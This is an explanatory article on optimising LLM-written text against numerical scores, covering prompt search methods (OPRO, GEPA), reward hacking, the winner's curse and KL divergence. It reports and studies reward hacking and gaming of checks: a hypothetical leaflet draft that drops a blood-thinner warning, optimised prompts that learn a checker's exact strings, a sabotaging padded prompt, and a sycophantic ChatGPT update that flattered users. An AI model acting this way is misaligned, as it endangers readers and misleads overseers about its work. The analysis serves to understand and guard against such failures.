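# Optimising LLM-written text against a numerical score: prompt search, reward hacking and correctness checks

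## The parts of a score-driven writing loop

A large language model (LLM) generates text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. In a score-driven writing loop, an LLM proposes a version of some text, another component scores it, a rule compares the score with earlier ones, and the LLM proposes another version. Companies and researchers use such loops to simplify medical writing, sharpen advertisements and find better prompts for other LLMs. The score measures only part of what people want from a text, so a loop can raise it while accuracy and other qualities get worse. One remedy is a separate checker that compares the text with a trusted source. How much this helps depends on how well the checker still catches errors once the loop favours any text that passes it.

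### Propose, score, compare, propose again

The *candidate* is the version of the text being scored. The *scorer* is whatever produces the score, and the *optimiser* is the LLM or procedure that uses earlier scores to write new candidates. A *stopping rule* determines when the loop ends.

Google built a system of this kind to make difficult texts easier to read, described in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The system started with a rough prompt for simplifying text. In each round, an LLM used the current prompt to simplify a set of short texts. A second LLM rated the readability of each result from 1 to 10, and a third compared each result with its original and listed the errors. The prompt's score was the average readability rating minus the average error score. An optimiser LLM then revised the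 prompt for the next round.

A loop takes far more computation than a single request, but a single request often misses the target score. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that LLMs consistently improve readability scores but have trouble reaching a specified grade level, such as the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends.

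*Feedback Descent* (2025) describes a simpler loop than Google's. The loop keeps a single best text and has an LLM try to improve it. An evaluator picks the better of the two versions and adds written comments, which go into the next request even if the new version was rejected. Other designs keep many candidates at once, and the choice of search method matters a good deal.

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) end their loop when the LLM can no longer propose anything that scores higher, or after a maximum number of steps. (They use "scorer" more narrowly, for the LLM that answers test questions using a candidate prompt. The score is the share of correct answers.) Guidroz and colleagues stopped theirs by hand after 824 rounds, when improvement had levelled off. Both rules rely on the score, but a flat score is no evidence that the text is as good as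 it will get, since its real quality may have peaked many rounds earlier.

### One text, a reusable prompt, or the model itself

*Output refinement* repeatedly rewrites one text, which is the final product. *Prompt optimisation* rewrites the instructions from which an LLM will later produce many texts. *Weight training* changes the model's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

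Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model's weights against a score. The model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely. After many adjustments, the model tends to write responses that would score highly, even with no scorer present.

How far a mistake spreads depends on what the loop changes. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a misleading explanation from one refinement loop may affect one answer, whereas a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. However, people can read a prompt, compare versions and go back to an old one, while weights are much harder to inspect. A prompt's effects are still hard to predict from reading it, because a single added line can substantially change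 an LLM's behaviour.

Wahi also treats selection as a separate category. Its standard form, *best-of-n*, draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither the prompt nor the weights change, and no candidate builds on an earlier one, but the score still decides which text reaches the reader, so the scorer's errors matter. Wahi argues against any universal ranking of the methods by danger, including one that puts weight training at the top. A small change to a prompt can exploit a flaw in the scorer that a long training run never does.

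### Where the number comes from

Some scorers are formulas. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT-generated text on downstream tasks* (2023) sets out in full, is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

where a higher result means an easier text. Nothing else enters the calculation. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" have the same number of words and syllables, so both score 100.2.

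Readability formulas are rough even as measures of readability. In *PlainPairs*, Kraishan (2026) analysed the official Medication Guides that accompany many US prescription medicines. The median school grade was 8.7 on Flesch-Kincaid and 11.1 on SMOG, two common formulas. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) compared eight formulas and 1,066 linguistic features with people's ratings of how simple 600 simplified sentences were. No measure had a correlation much above 0.2 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

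A fixed program can also count right answers, as in Yang and colleagues' loop. That score depends on correctness, but it only works for questions with known answers and doesn't measure how the model reached its answers.

Other scorers are predictive models, which estimate how people would respond to a text. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe one that Meta trained on past Facebook advertisements that differed only in their wording. The model learned from which version drew more clicks per view, and then served as the scorer in weight training. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, those given the resulting LLM had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given an earlier one. The predictive model's score reflects only what affected clicks in the past data, so it rewards truth only to the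 extent that truth attracted clicks. Its predictions can also be wrong. Training against the score alone tended to make the advertisements too long, so Jiang and colleagues had to subtract a penalty for length.

An LLM judge is an LLM instructed to grade text, like the readability rater in Google's system. Unlike a syllable count, it can respond to meaning, but its score reflects its own habits and gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a compression of one model's approximation of human values, in place of the values themselves. In a case Wahi reports, a revised prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

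The score can come directly from human behaviour, such as clicks, purchases or ratings, but these record how readers reacted, not whether they were right to react that way. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes in combination, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. A small trial before the release had not exposed the problem because its users seemed to like the model.

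### Proxy and target

The *target* is the quality people want, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it. All the scores above are proxies, and some are proxies for other proxies. For example, Jiang and colleagues' scorer predicts clicks. They note that advertisers usually care about purchases but use clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

A proxy can be useful without matching the target exactly. Wang and colleagues treat a proxy as faulty when it ranks candidates differently from the target. A readability formula that rated every leaflet two grades too high would do no harm in a loop, because the best leaflet would still rank first. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score by exploiting its ranking errors or omissions, without a matching gain in the target.

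The target for simplified text has at least two parts, because the text should be both understandable and correct. Guidroz and colleagues tested understanding directly, in a randomised study with 4,563 participants. People who read the simplified versions answered 48.2% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for people who read the originals. So a loop that includes a check against the original can modestly improve comprehension.

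Accuracy needs its own measurement. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, medical experts rated hospital summaries that an LLM had simplified under two prompts. They agreed that the text was comprehensible for patients in 88% of ratings for one prompt and 97% for the other, and that it was correct in 85% and 80% respectively. With 60 ratings per prompt, the drop in correctness is only three ratings and could easily be chance, but anyone comparing the prompts on comprehensibility alone would not have seen it.

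### Three drafts of a medicine leaflet

Suppose a company wants an easier-to-read version of the leaflet for one of its medicines. The existing leaflet, which the company has checked and approved, lists several side effects, including stomach bleeding, and warns people who take blood thinners not to use the medicine. An LLM rewrites the leaflet in a loop, and the scorer is a readability formula rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The medicine, drafts and scores are invented.

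| Draft | Readability score (invented) | Content compared with the source leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | Accurate |
| B | 0.74 | Accurate, with shorter sentences and plainer words |
| C | 0.88 | Drops the blood-thinner warning; says the medicine has no side effects |

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring draft keeps Draft C. The scorer is working correctly, because Draft C is the easiest to read. Under the Flesch formula, for example, "This medicine can cause serious bleeding in the stomach" scores 56.7, while "This medicine has no side effects" scores 73.8. Side effects and warnings tend to need long words and extra clauses, so removing them is one of the easier ways to raise the score. A stronger optimiser would not help, because it would probably just reach something like Draft C sooner.

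Draft C would also be unlawful in many places. In the European Union, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a medicine's leaflet to be "clear and understandable" and to describe the adverse reactions that may occur in normal use. The readability score is a proxy for the first requirement only.

Draft C is an extreme case, but a similar loss of content has occurred when training a model's weights. Wang, Sterman and colleagues (2024), in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower*, trained a small LLM to rewrite scientific abstracts for the general public. In pilot runs, the only reward was a readability formula that combines sentence length with word length. The model often reduced the abstracts to overly short summaries, sometimes a single sentence. This is evidence that a model can drop content that lowers its score, as Draft C dropped the warning. The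 idea that a readability score also leads a model to invent claims such as "no side effects" needs separate evidence.

The next part of the loop is a *correctness judge*, a checker separate from the scorer that takes both the draft and the source leaflet as input. The formula's only input is the draft, and Draft C's word and syllable counts can't show that a warning was removed. With the source, the judge can find that "no side effects" contradicts the approved list. To find the missing warning, it has to look for each of the source's claims in the draft, because every sentence left in a draft can be true while something vital is absent. The error check in Google's system worked in both directions, looking for each of the original's claims in the rewrite and listing any claims that the rewrite had added.

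Such a judge assesses *factual consistency*, meaning agreement between a text's claims and a given source. A consistent text can still be false. If the approved leaflet gave the wrong dose, a draft that repeated the dose would be consistent with it. The standard is still sensible for leaflets, since *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, holds that patient leaflets should agree with the approved product information. If the judge works and the loop rejects every draft that fails it, the loop discards Draft C and keeps Draft B, whose readability score is 0.14 lower.

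## How an LLM searches for better prompts and texts

An optimiser LLM bases each new attempt on the feedback it receives about earlier ones. Much of the development since 2023 has gone into this feedback, which began as a list of scores and now often includes a full record of what the model did and where it failed.

### OPRO: a ranked list of past prompts

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a loop that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on a *meta-prompt*, which is a prompt that asks for better prompts. In their main experiment, the loop searched for an instruction that would help PaLM 2-L, a Google model, solve the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The meta-prompt contained the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, three sample problems with answers, and a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. It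 listed the instructions from lowest score to highest, which worked better than the reverse or a random order, possibly because the end of a prompt influences an LLM most.

At each step, OPRO sends the meta-prompt to the optimiser LLM eight times and collects up to eight new instructions. PaLM 2-L then answers a fixed sample of about 260 training problems using each instruction, and the share of correct answers is that instruction's score. OPRO adds the new instructions to the list and keeps the 20 with the highest scores.

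One run started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the sample. By step 4 the loop found "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and by step 6 "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). A hundred steps later it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". On the separate test problems, that instruction scored 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for the well-known human-written instruction "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% for no instruction.

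These figures are for models from 2023. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) used a small recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, which solved 95% of GSM8K problems before any optimisation, so a better prompt could improve its score only slightly.

The history of attempts clearly helped OPRO. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once, without any earlier scores, none beat the starting instruction. The search also went less well when they kept the ordered list but hid the scores. But scores alone give the optimiser little to reason from. An LLM can imitate the phrasing of high-scoring instructions, but it has no explanation of why some score higher than others. For example, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on the test problems and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which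 combines the two, scored 49.4%.

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with each model writing instructions for itself. Google's Gemini-Pro scored 71.3% with the standard phrase "Let's think step by step" and 76.9% with its own best instruction. Three of the four open models did worse with OPRO than with the standard phrase. Mistral 7B fell from 37.5% to 32.1%, and Llama-2-70B from 39.4% to 28.0%. The smallest, Llama-2-7B, gained about five points. Since each model wrote and followed its own instructions, the results can't fully distinguish poor instructions from poor responses to good ones.

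The result may not hold for newer small models. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B rewrite its own one-sentence instruction for TREC, a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they need. The model's score rose by 37 to 39 percentage points, and nearly all of the gain came from the first rewrite. Unlike OPRO, their loop showed the model several of its own failures.

### GEPA: reading the failures

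Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a whole optimiser around failures. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA divides the training cases into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a Pareto set, on which it only scores prompts. It starts with a pool of one prompt and repeats these steps:

1. GEPA picks a parent prompt from the pool.
2. It runs the parent on a *minibatch*, a few cases drawn at random from the feedback set. It records the model's reasoning, output and score, along with any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements.
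3. An LLM reads this record alongside the parent prompt, diagnoses in writing what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt. This is the *reflection* step.
4. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same minibatch and discards it unless the average score improves.
5. A prompt that passes this test joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every case in the Pareto set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the Pareto set. The test in step 4 saves money because a bad proposal uses only a few runs instead of a full evaluation.

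The resulting prompts are much longer than OPRO's one-liners. One system answers questions by searching for documents twice, and its starting prompt asked only for a second search query, given the question and a summary of the first document. GEPA's version ran to about a page and included advice that an LLM could hardly work out from an accuracy figure: if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the second query should name the region.

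Some of the instructions that reflection adds to a prompt have more to do with the scorer than with the task. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), one GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt told the model, among other things, to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular format, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched exactly. These instructions are useful if the format matters to the people using the answers, but they don't improve the model's mathematics.

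Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. They applied both methods to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on six tasks, including competition maths, following precise instructions, and answering questions that need several documents. GRPO used 24,000 *rollouts* per task, each a scored run of the system on one case, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA averaged 54.9% across the tasks, GRPO 48.9% and the unmodified system 45.2%. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on one task, the AIME maths competition, by 38% to 32%.

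GEPA's other headline result is that it needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from the instruction-following task, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GRPO ended that task slightly below the unmodified system (35.9% against 36.9%), so the ratio compares GEPA with a training run that produced no improvement. GEPA still used far fewer rollouts over complete runs, about a sixth as many as GRPO on average.

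### What the Pareto set protects

Agrawal and colleagues found that always revising the prompt with the best average score often stalls, because the loop uses its budget on failed attempts to improve one early success. Over four tasks, this method gained 6.1 points and keeping the top four prompts gained 5.1, while GEPA's own rule for choosing which prompt to revise gained 12.4.

For each case in the Pareto set, GEPA finds the prompts with the highest score. Only these prompts can be parents. GEPA also removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. It then picks a parent at random from the remaining prompts, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of cases on which it is best.

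Suppose GEPA is searching for a prompt that simplifies medicine leaflets, and the scorer is a readability measure from 0 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Leaflet 1 | Leaflet 2 | Leaflet 3 | Leaflet 4 | Average | Keeps every warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | No |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.65 | No |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Yes |

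Prompt A is best on three leaflets and B on one, so GEPA revises A three times in four and B one time in four. GEPA keeps B despite its lower average because B handles Leaflet 4 better than A does. Prompt C has the same average as B but isn't best on any leaflet, so GEPA never revises it. The last column doesn't affect these choices, since the scorer measures only readability.

The Pareto set keeps prompts that have each solved some case unusually well, so that a prompt derived from them might combine their strengths. This preserves variety across cases, but it doesn't protect a second quality such as truth. The name can be misleading because "Pareto" more often refers to trade-offs between different goals, such as price and quality. A loop can keep a Pareto set of that kind, but only if it scores each goal separately.

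In the run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, the minibatch test rejected bad proposals early, while the Pareto set kept one prompt available as a parent even though others in the pool had higher overall scores.

A varied pool of prompts does not guarantee that the winning prompt will produce varied outputs. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a GEPA prompt made Qwen3-8B clearly stronger at noughts and crosses, but the number of different games it played in 200 games against one fixed opponent fell from 96 to 6. This loss of variety may not matter in noughts and crosses, but it would matter to a company that wants fifty different advertisements from one prompt.

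### What written feedback adds to a number

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's chocolate but wants more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake beat one that got 3, but has to bake more cakes to find out about the cherries. Similarly, a score of 0.62 for a leaflet doesn't show which sentence is hard to read, whether the problem is vocabulary or layout, or what to leave alone.

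*Feedback Descent*, the paper behind that article, offers a mathematical argument for how much this costs. Suppose a text can vary in d independent ways. If each comment points, on average, in a direction that raises the score, then after N revisions the expected gap to the best possible score is at most

(1 − α)^N × the starting gap

where α depends on the quality of the comments and not on d. If the loop instead draws N candidates at random and keeps the best, the gap shrinks no faster than N^(−2/d). Halving it then takes 2^(d/2) times as many candidates, which is 32 times as many when d is 10 and about a million billion times as many when d is 100. With comments good enough to make α just 0.01, halving the gap takes 69 revisions whatever d is.

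*Feedback Descent* calls this model highly idealised. Text isn't a point in a smooth space, comments sometimes contradict each other, and blind random sampling is a weak baseline. OPRO also receives only scores, but it uses them to decide what to try next.

The experiments are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of the comments. One task was to design molecules that bind to a given protein, with a simulation estimating how well each one bound. Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer simulations on average than REINVENT, a specialised reinforcement-learning method. However, it also gave its LLM chemical data about each molecule and background on the protein, and the LLM had already learned some chemistry. In prompt optimisation, Feedback Descent roughly matched GEPA, scoring higher on some tasks and lower on others. With Qwen3-8B it scored 60.0% to GEPA's 52.3% at checking claims against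 several documents. With GPT-4.1 mini it scored 85.7 to GEPA's 94.5 on a privacy task. Both methods use written feedback, so comparing them doesn't show how much that feedback helps.

*MoMHa* (2026) ran a better test, changing only the feedback in a search over LLM systems for classifying text. The best system found was 41.0% accurate with scores alone, 57.0% with full records of each run, and 34.9% with scores plus a written summary. The summaries probably did worse than scores alone because they left out which of several LLM calls had caused a failure. This was one synthetic task, but it suggests that feedback helps by locating the fault, and that vague prose may do harm. *What Should the Reflector See?* (2026) compared ways of choosing the evidence for the reflecting LLM and found none that was best on every task.

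Similar evidence comes from training a model's weights. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), replacing a judge's critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect lowered performance in most of the comparisons.

*LILO* (2025) reports that LLMs working from written feedback alone often stop improving. Its method converts this feedback into numerical estimates and feeds them to Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that tracks the uncertainty about untried options. With this addition, the results kept improving.

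Written feedback speeds up the search for a higher score, whatever the score measures. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on a set of computing tasks that a program checks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and accumulated "lessons" tied to individual tasks, including the exact strings that the checking program looks for in the output. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for harmless-looking additions that would lower accuracy. It found a prompt, padded with trivia about honey and dolphins, that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME problems from 76% to 10%.

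### When simpler search or weight training does better

GEPA's gains might come from reflection and the Pareto set, or just from trying many prompts and keeping the best. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this with a stripped-down search. An LLM receives a few randomly chosen examples of the task and writes a prompt. The loop scores the prompt on 15 to 50 validation cases, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and repeats with new examples. The LLM never receives scores, failures or earlier prompts.

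On GPT-4.1 mini, the simple search and GEPA both averaged 61.1% over six tasks. The simple search used 55% fewer rollouts and cost an average of $7.70 per task, against $11.34 for GEPA. Its prompts were also much shorter. On the privacy task, one of its prompts, 742 characters long, stated a general rule for removing personal details, while GEPA's prompt listed exceptions learned from particular cases, and those exceptions didn't carry over to the test.

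The two methods have equal averages, but each did better on some tasks. GEPA led by 6.0 points on questions that need several documents and by 4.7 on one set of maths problems. The simple search led on instruction following, privacy and claim checking, though on claim checking it needed as many rollouts as GEPA. Most of these results come from single runs, so the ranking on any one task could change with more runs. Even so, the study gives a reason to compare complicated optimisers with a simple search, because a gain over the starting prompt may come from the number of attempts.

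*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a search for a few opening words that would get a model to reason. The search used no answers to the problems. On three maths benchmarks, the openings it found beat those that GEPA found using answers and an outside LLM, but the comparison included only one GEPA run per model.

Prompt search sometimes doesn't help. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search on leading reasoning models, and six optimisation methods tied on 190 difficult questions. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can correct how a model approaches or presents an answer but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. This fits GEPA's large gains from document search and answer formats. It also suggests that the average gains from 2023 and 2025 poorly predict how much the same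 methods would help a stronger model.

Training a model's weights can produce improvements that prompts can't, and the two methods can be combined. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) tested both on a difficult set of claim-checking problems. Reinforcement learning alone reached 16.4% accuracy, and running GEPA on the trained model raised that to 19.3%. Alternating between the two during training reached 21.2%. When researchers gave the resulting model a prompt that GEPA had written for the original model, accuracy dropped to 17.9%, so the weights and the prompt had adapted to each other. A prompt optimised for one model may need optimising again after the model is updated.

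### Why the winner looks better than it is

All these methods choose the candidate with the highest measured score, and that introduces an error even when the scorer is perfectly fair. Suppose an optimiser has written 20 prompts that are equally good, each of which would answer 70% of all possible cases correctly. The loop tests each prompt on 50 cases. Because 50 cases are a small sample, chance moves each measured accuracy up or down, with a standard deviation of

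√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The best prompt will therefore appear to score about 70 + 1.87 × 6.5, or 82%. The loop's log shows a gain of 12 points where there was none.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. It grows with the number of candidate prompts and shrinks with the number of test cases. The best of 200 such prompts would appear to score about 87%, and the best of 20 prompts tested on 500 cases each would appear to score about 74%. These figures assume that each prompt's luck is independent. If all 20 are tested on the same 50 cases, as they are in most loops, they share some of their luck and the overstatement is smaller.

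Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. In the simplest version of Hu and Tang's model, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the chance errors that differ between them. In the example s is zero, so none of the lead is real. If s were also 6.5 points, half of it would be. In Hu and Tang's own runs with 16 test cases, the genuine share ranged from 1% to 51%.

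The remedy is to score the winning prompt again on fresh cases. Because these cases played no part in choosing the prompt, its expected score on them is its true accuracy of 70%. A test on 50 fresh cases could still give 64% or 76%, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the separate data keep the choice of prompt from biasing the estimate. They aren't needed to stop the model from learning the answers, since nobody is training it. If a team uses the fresh cases to choose between three finalists, the winner's score on those cases is biased again.

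Hu and Tang measured the problem in GEPA, choosing prompts on a small validation set and checking them on 600 held-out cases. With 16 validation cases, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' queries they showed 18.8 points for a real 1.2, and on GSM8K they showed 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 validation cases, measured and real gains were within 3 points of each other. (GEPA's published results don't have this bias, because Agrawal and colleagues used separate test sets.)

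OPRO's reported training accuracies were often 5 to 20 percentage points above its test accuracies. The same bias may slightly inflate the 80.2%, because Yang and colleagues reported the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of optimiser and scorer. With 1,319 test problems, the effect is probably at most one or two percentage points.

An optimiser can overstate a prompt's gain and still choose a good prompt. In Hu and Tang's tests, GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 validation cases than with 16, partly because the smaller set left more of the budget for search. MIPROv2, an optimiser that searches a fixed pool of instructions, chose better with more cases, gaining 11.4 points on TREC instead of 5.8. A prompt that scores well by luck can also keep better prompts from replacing it. If the leading prompt has a true accuracy of 70% but a stored score of 82%, a new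 prompt with a true accuracy of 78% will usually lose to it. Hu and Tang found signs of this effect but couldn't establish how much it hurts performance.

A large gap between validation and test scores can also have other causes. On the instruction-following task, the prompt that Chen's simple search chose for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% in the test. The rollout budget works out to 20 prompts tried on 30 validation cases each. If the prompts were equally good, luck would account for about 17 points of the gap, by the arithmetic above. Most of the rest is probably because the validation cases were easier than the test cases. Fresh cases therefore need to resemble those the prompt will be used on.

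LLMs also add noise, since the same prompt can produce different answers to the same question. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an LLM agent running a prompt search retested its best candidate and got a score 4.2 points lower. It then decided to rely only on consistent improvements of 3 to 5 points.

Hu and Tang retested the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh cases each, which added only about a tenth to the cost of a run with 16 selection cases. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Confirming a gain of only a few points would take several hundred cases.

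Testing on fresh cases corrects for lucky scores, but it doesn't correct a scorer that measures the wrong thing. When the loop is refining a single text, a readability formula involves no luck, so the leaflet draft that scored 0.88 after losing its blood-thinner warning would score 0.88 every time.

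## When a rising score stops meaning better text

We need two functions to state exactly how a scorer can measure the wrong thing. For a text y, let T(y) be its value on the target and P(y) its proxy score. An LLM can write many texts from one prompt, so a loop often compares averages. Let π be the whole system that produces the text, consisting of the model, its prompt and any rule for choosing among drafts. Let T(π) and P(π) be the averages of T and P over the texts that π produces.

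The loop has access only to P. Nobody can measure T perfectly, although expert reviews and comprehension tests can estimate it. Wahi therefore asks researchers to state what their independent measure covers, instead of treating it as the truth.

### Hacking and over-optimisation

Suppose a loop replaces π with a new system π′. *Over-optimisation* is a step at which

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π)

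Reward hacking is broader because it also includes cases where the target stays the same or improves by less than the score suggests. A loop can hack its scorer from the first round, in which case the target never rises.

Other papers define reward hacking differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls P and T *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of systems in opposite orders, even if no search ever moves from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses "reward hacking" only when the optimised system does worse on the target than the system it started from. By that definition, a loop can lose most of its early gains without any reward hacking.

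Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen never ranks two cleaning plans the wrong way round. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic sometimes does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things if together they matter no more than any single thing it includes. A readability score for medicine leaflets fails this test, since one missing warning can outweigh any gain in readability.

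### What can be mistaken for hacking

A rising score, or a disappointing result, can have several causes.

| What happened | Proxy score in the loop | Proxy score on fresh cases | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Rises | Stays up | Rises |
| Selection noise | Rises | Falls back | Rises less than the score, or not at all |
| Scorer wrong by a constant | Rises | Stays up | Rises by the same amount |
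| Failure to improve | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stays up | No matching rise |
| Over-optimisation | Rises | Stays up | Falls |

A constant error in the score matters only when a rule depends on the absolute level, such as "stop at 0.9". The readability formula that rated every leaflet two grades too high did not change how the leaflets ranked against each other.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them without changing that order doesn't affect which text it picks. Prompt optimisation compares average scores, so the same rescaling can change which prompt wins. Suppose prompt A always produces leaflets of quality 0.5, while prompt B produces quality 0.1 half the time and 0.8 the other half. Prompt A is better on average, by 0.50 to 0.45. A scorer that returns the square of the quality ranks all the leaflets correctly, but it gives prompt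 A an average of 0.25 and prompt B an average of 0.325, so the loop picks the worse prompt.

This sensitivity to averages underlies the main result of Skalse and colleagues. If the possible systems include every random mixture of behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all systems exactly as the target does, or if one of the two functions is constant. For almost every useful proxy, some change of system therefore raises the proxy score while lowering the target score, though a particular loop may never make such a change.

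Plain failure to improve is a different problem, because the proxy score doesn't rise either. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a case where the proxy rose but performance didn't improve. They had a robot controller propose several actions and used a simulator with deliberate errors to pick one. On a task of placing a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while an accurate simulator's score for the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task. When they used the accurate simulator to pick, the robot completed it every time, so good actions were available but selection by the faulty scores missed them.

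Selection noise, the winner's curse, disappears on fresh cases. But a scorer can also make random errors that repeat on every retest, because they depend on the text itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. If P is T plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, the average target value of texts with score p is

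mean of T + (p − mean of P) × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(error))

The fraction has the same form as the genuine share of the winner's lead in Hu and Tang's model. If the two variances are equal, texts that score 0.2 above the mean are on average only 0.1 better than the mean. The score exaggerates the gain, but texts with higher scores are still better on average, so this kind of error can't cause over-optimisation by itself.

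The effect of best-of-n depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n keeps improving the text with normal errors but levels off with Laplace errors, which include more extreme values. If the errors have still heavier tails, a very high score eventually indicates only an extreme error, and the chosen text is no better than a random one. It can be even worse than random if the scorer's errors are largest on bad texts, because in a big enough pool the top score then tends to go to a bad text with a huge error in its favour. A scorer that is consistent on complete leaflets but erratic on garbled ones would have this flaw.

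### KL divergence: how far the outputs have moved

Researchers often plot quality against the distance between the optimised system's outputs and the original ones. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(π′ ‖ π) = the average of log [π′(y) / π(y)] over texts y drawn from π′

Here π(y) is the probability that the original system writes y, and π′(y) is the probability that the new one does. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. If the two systems behave identically, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0.

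Suppose half of the original leaflet drafts keep a warning and half drop it, and the new system drops it 90% of the time. With only these two outcomes, the KL divergence of the new system from the original is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would also be 0.37 if the new system instead kept the warning 90% of the time, because KL divergence measures how much the behaviour changed and not whether the change was good.

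For best-of-n there is a simple limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. The limit grows slowly, reaching only 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

The formula can be derived from percentiles. Let u be a text's rank by proxy score among all the texts the original system could write, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n drafts has probability density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the result is log n − (n − 1)/n.

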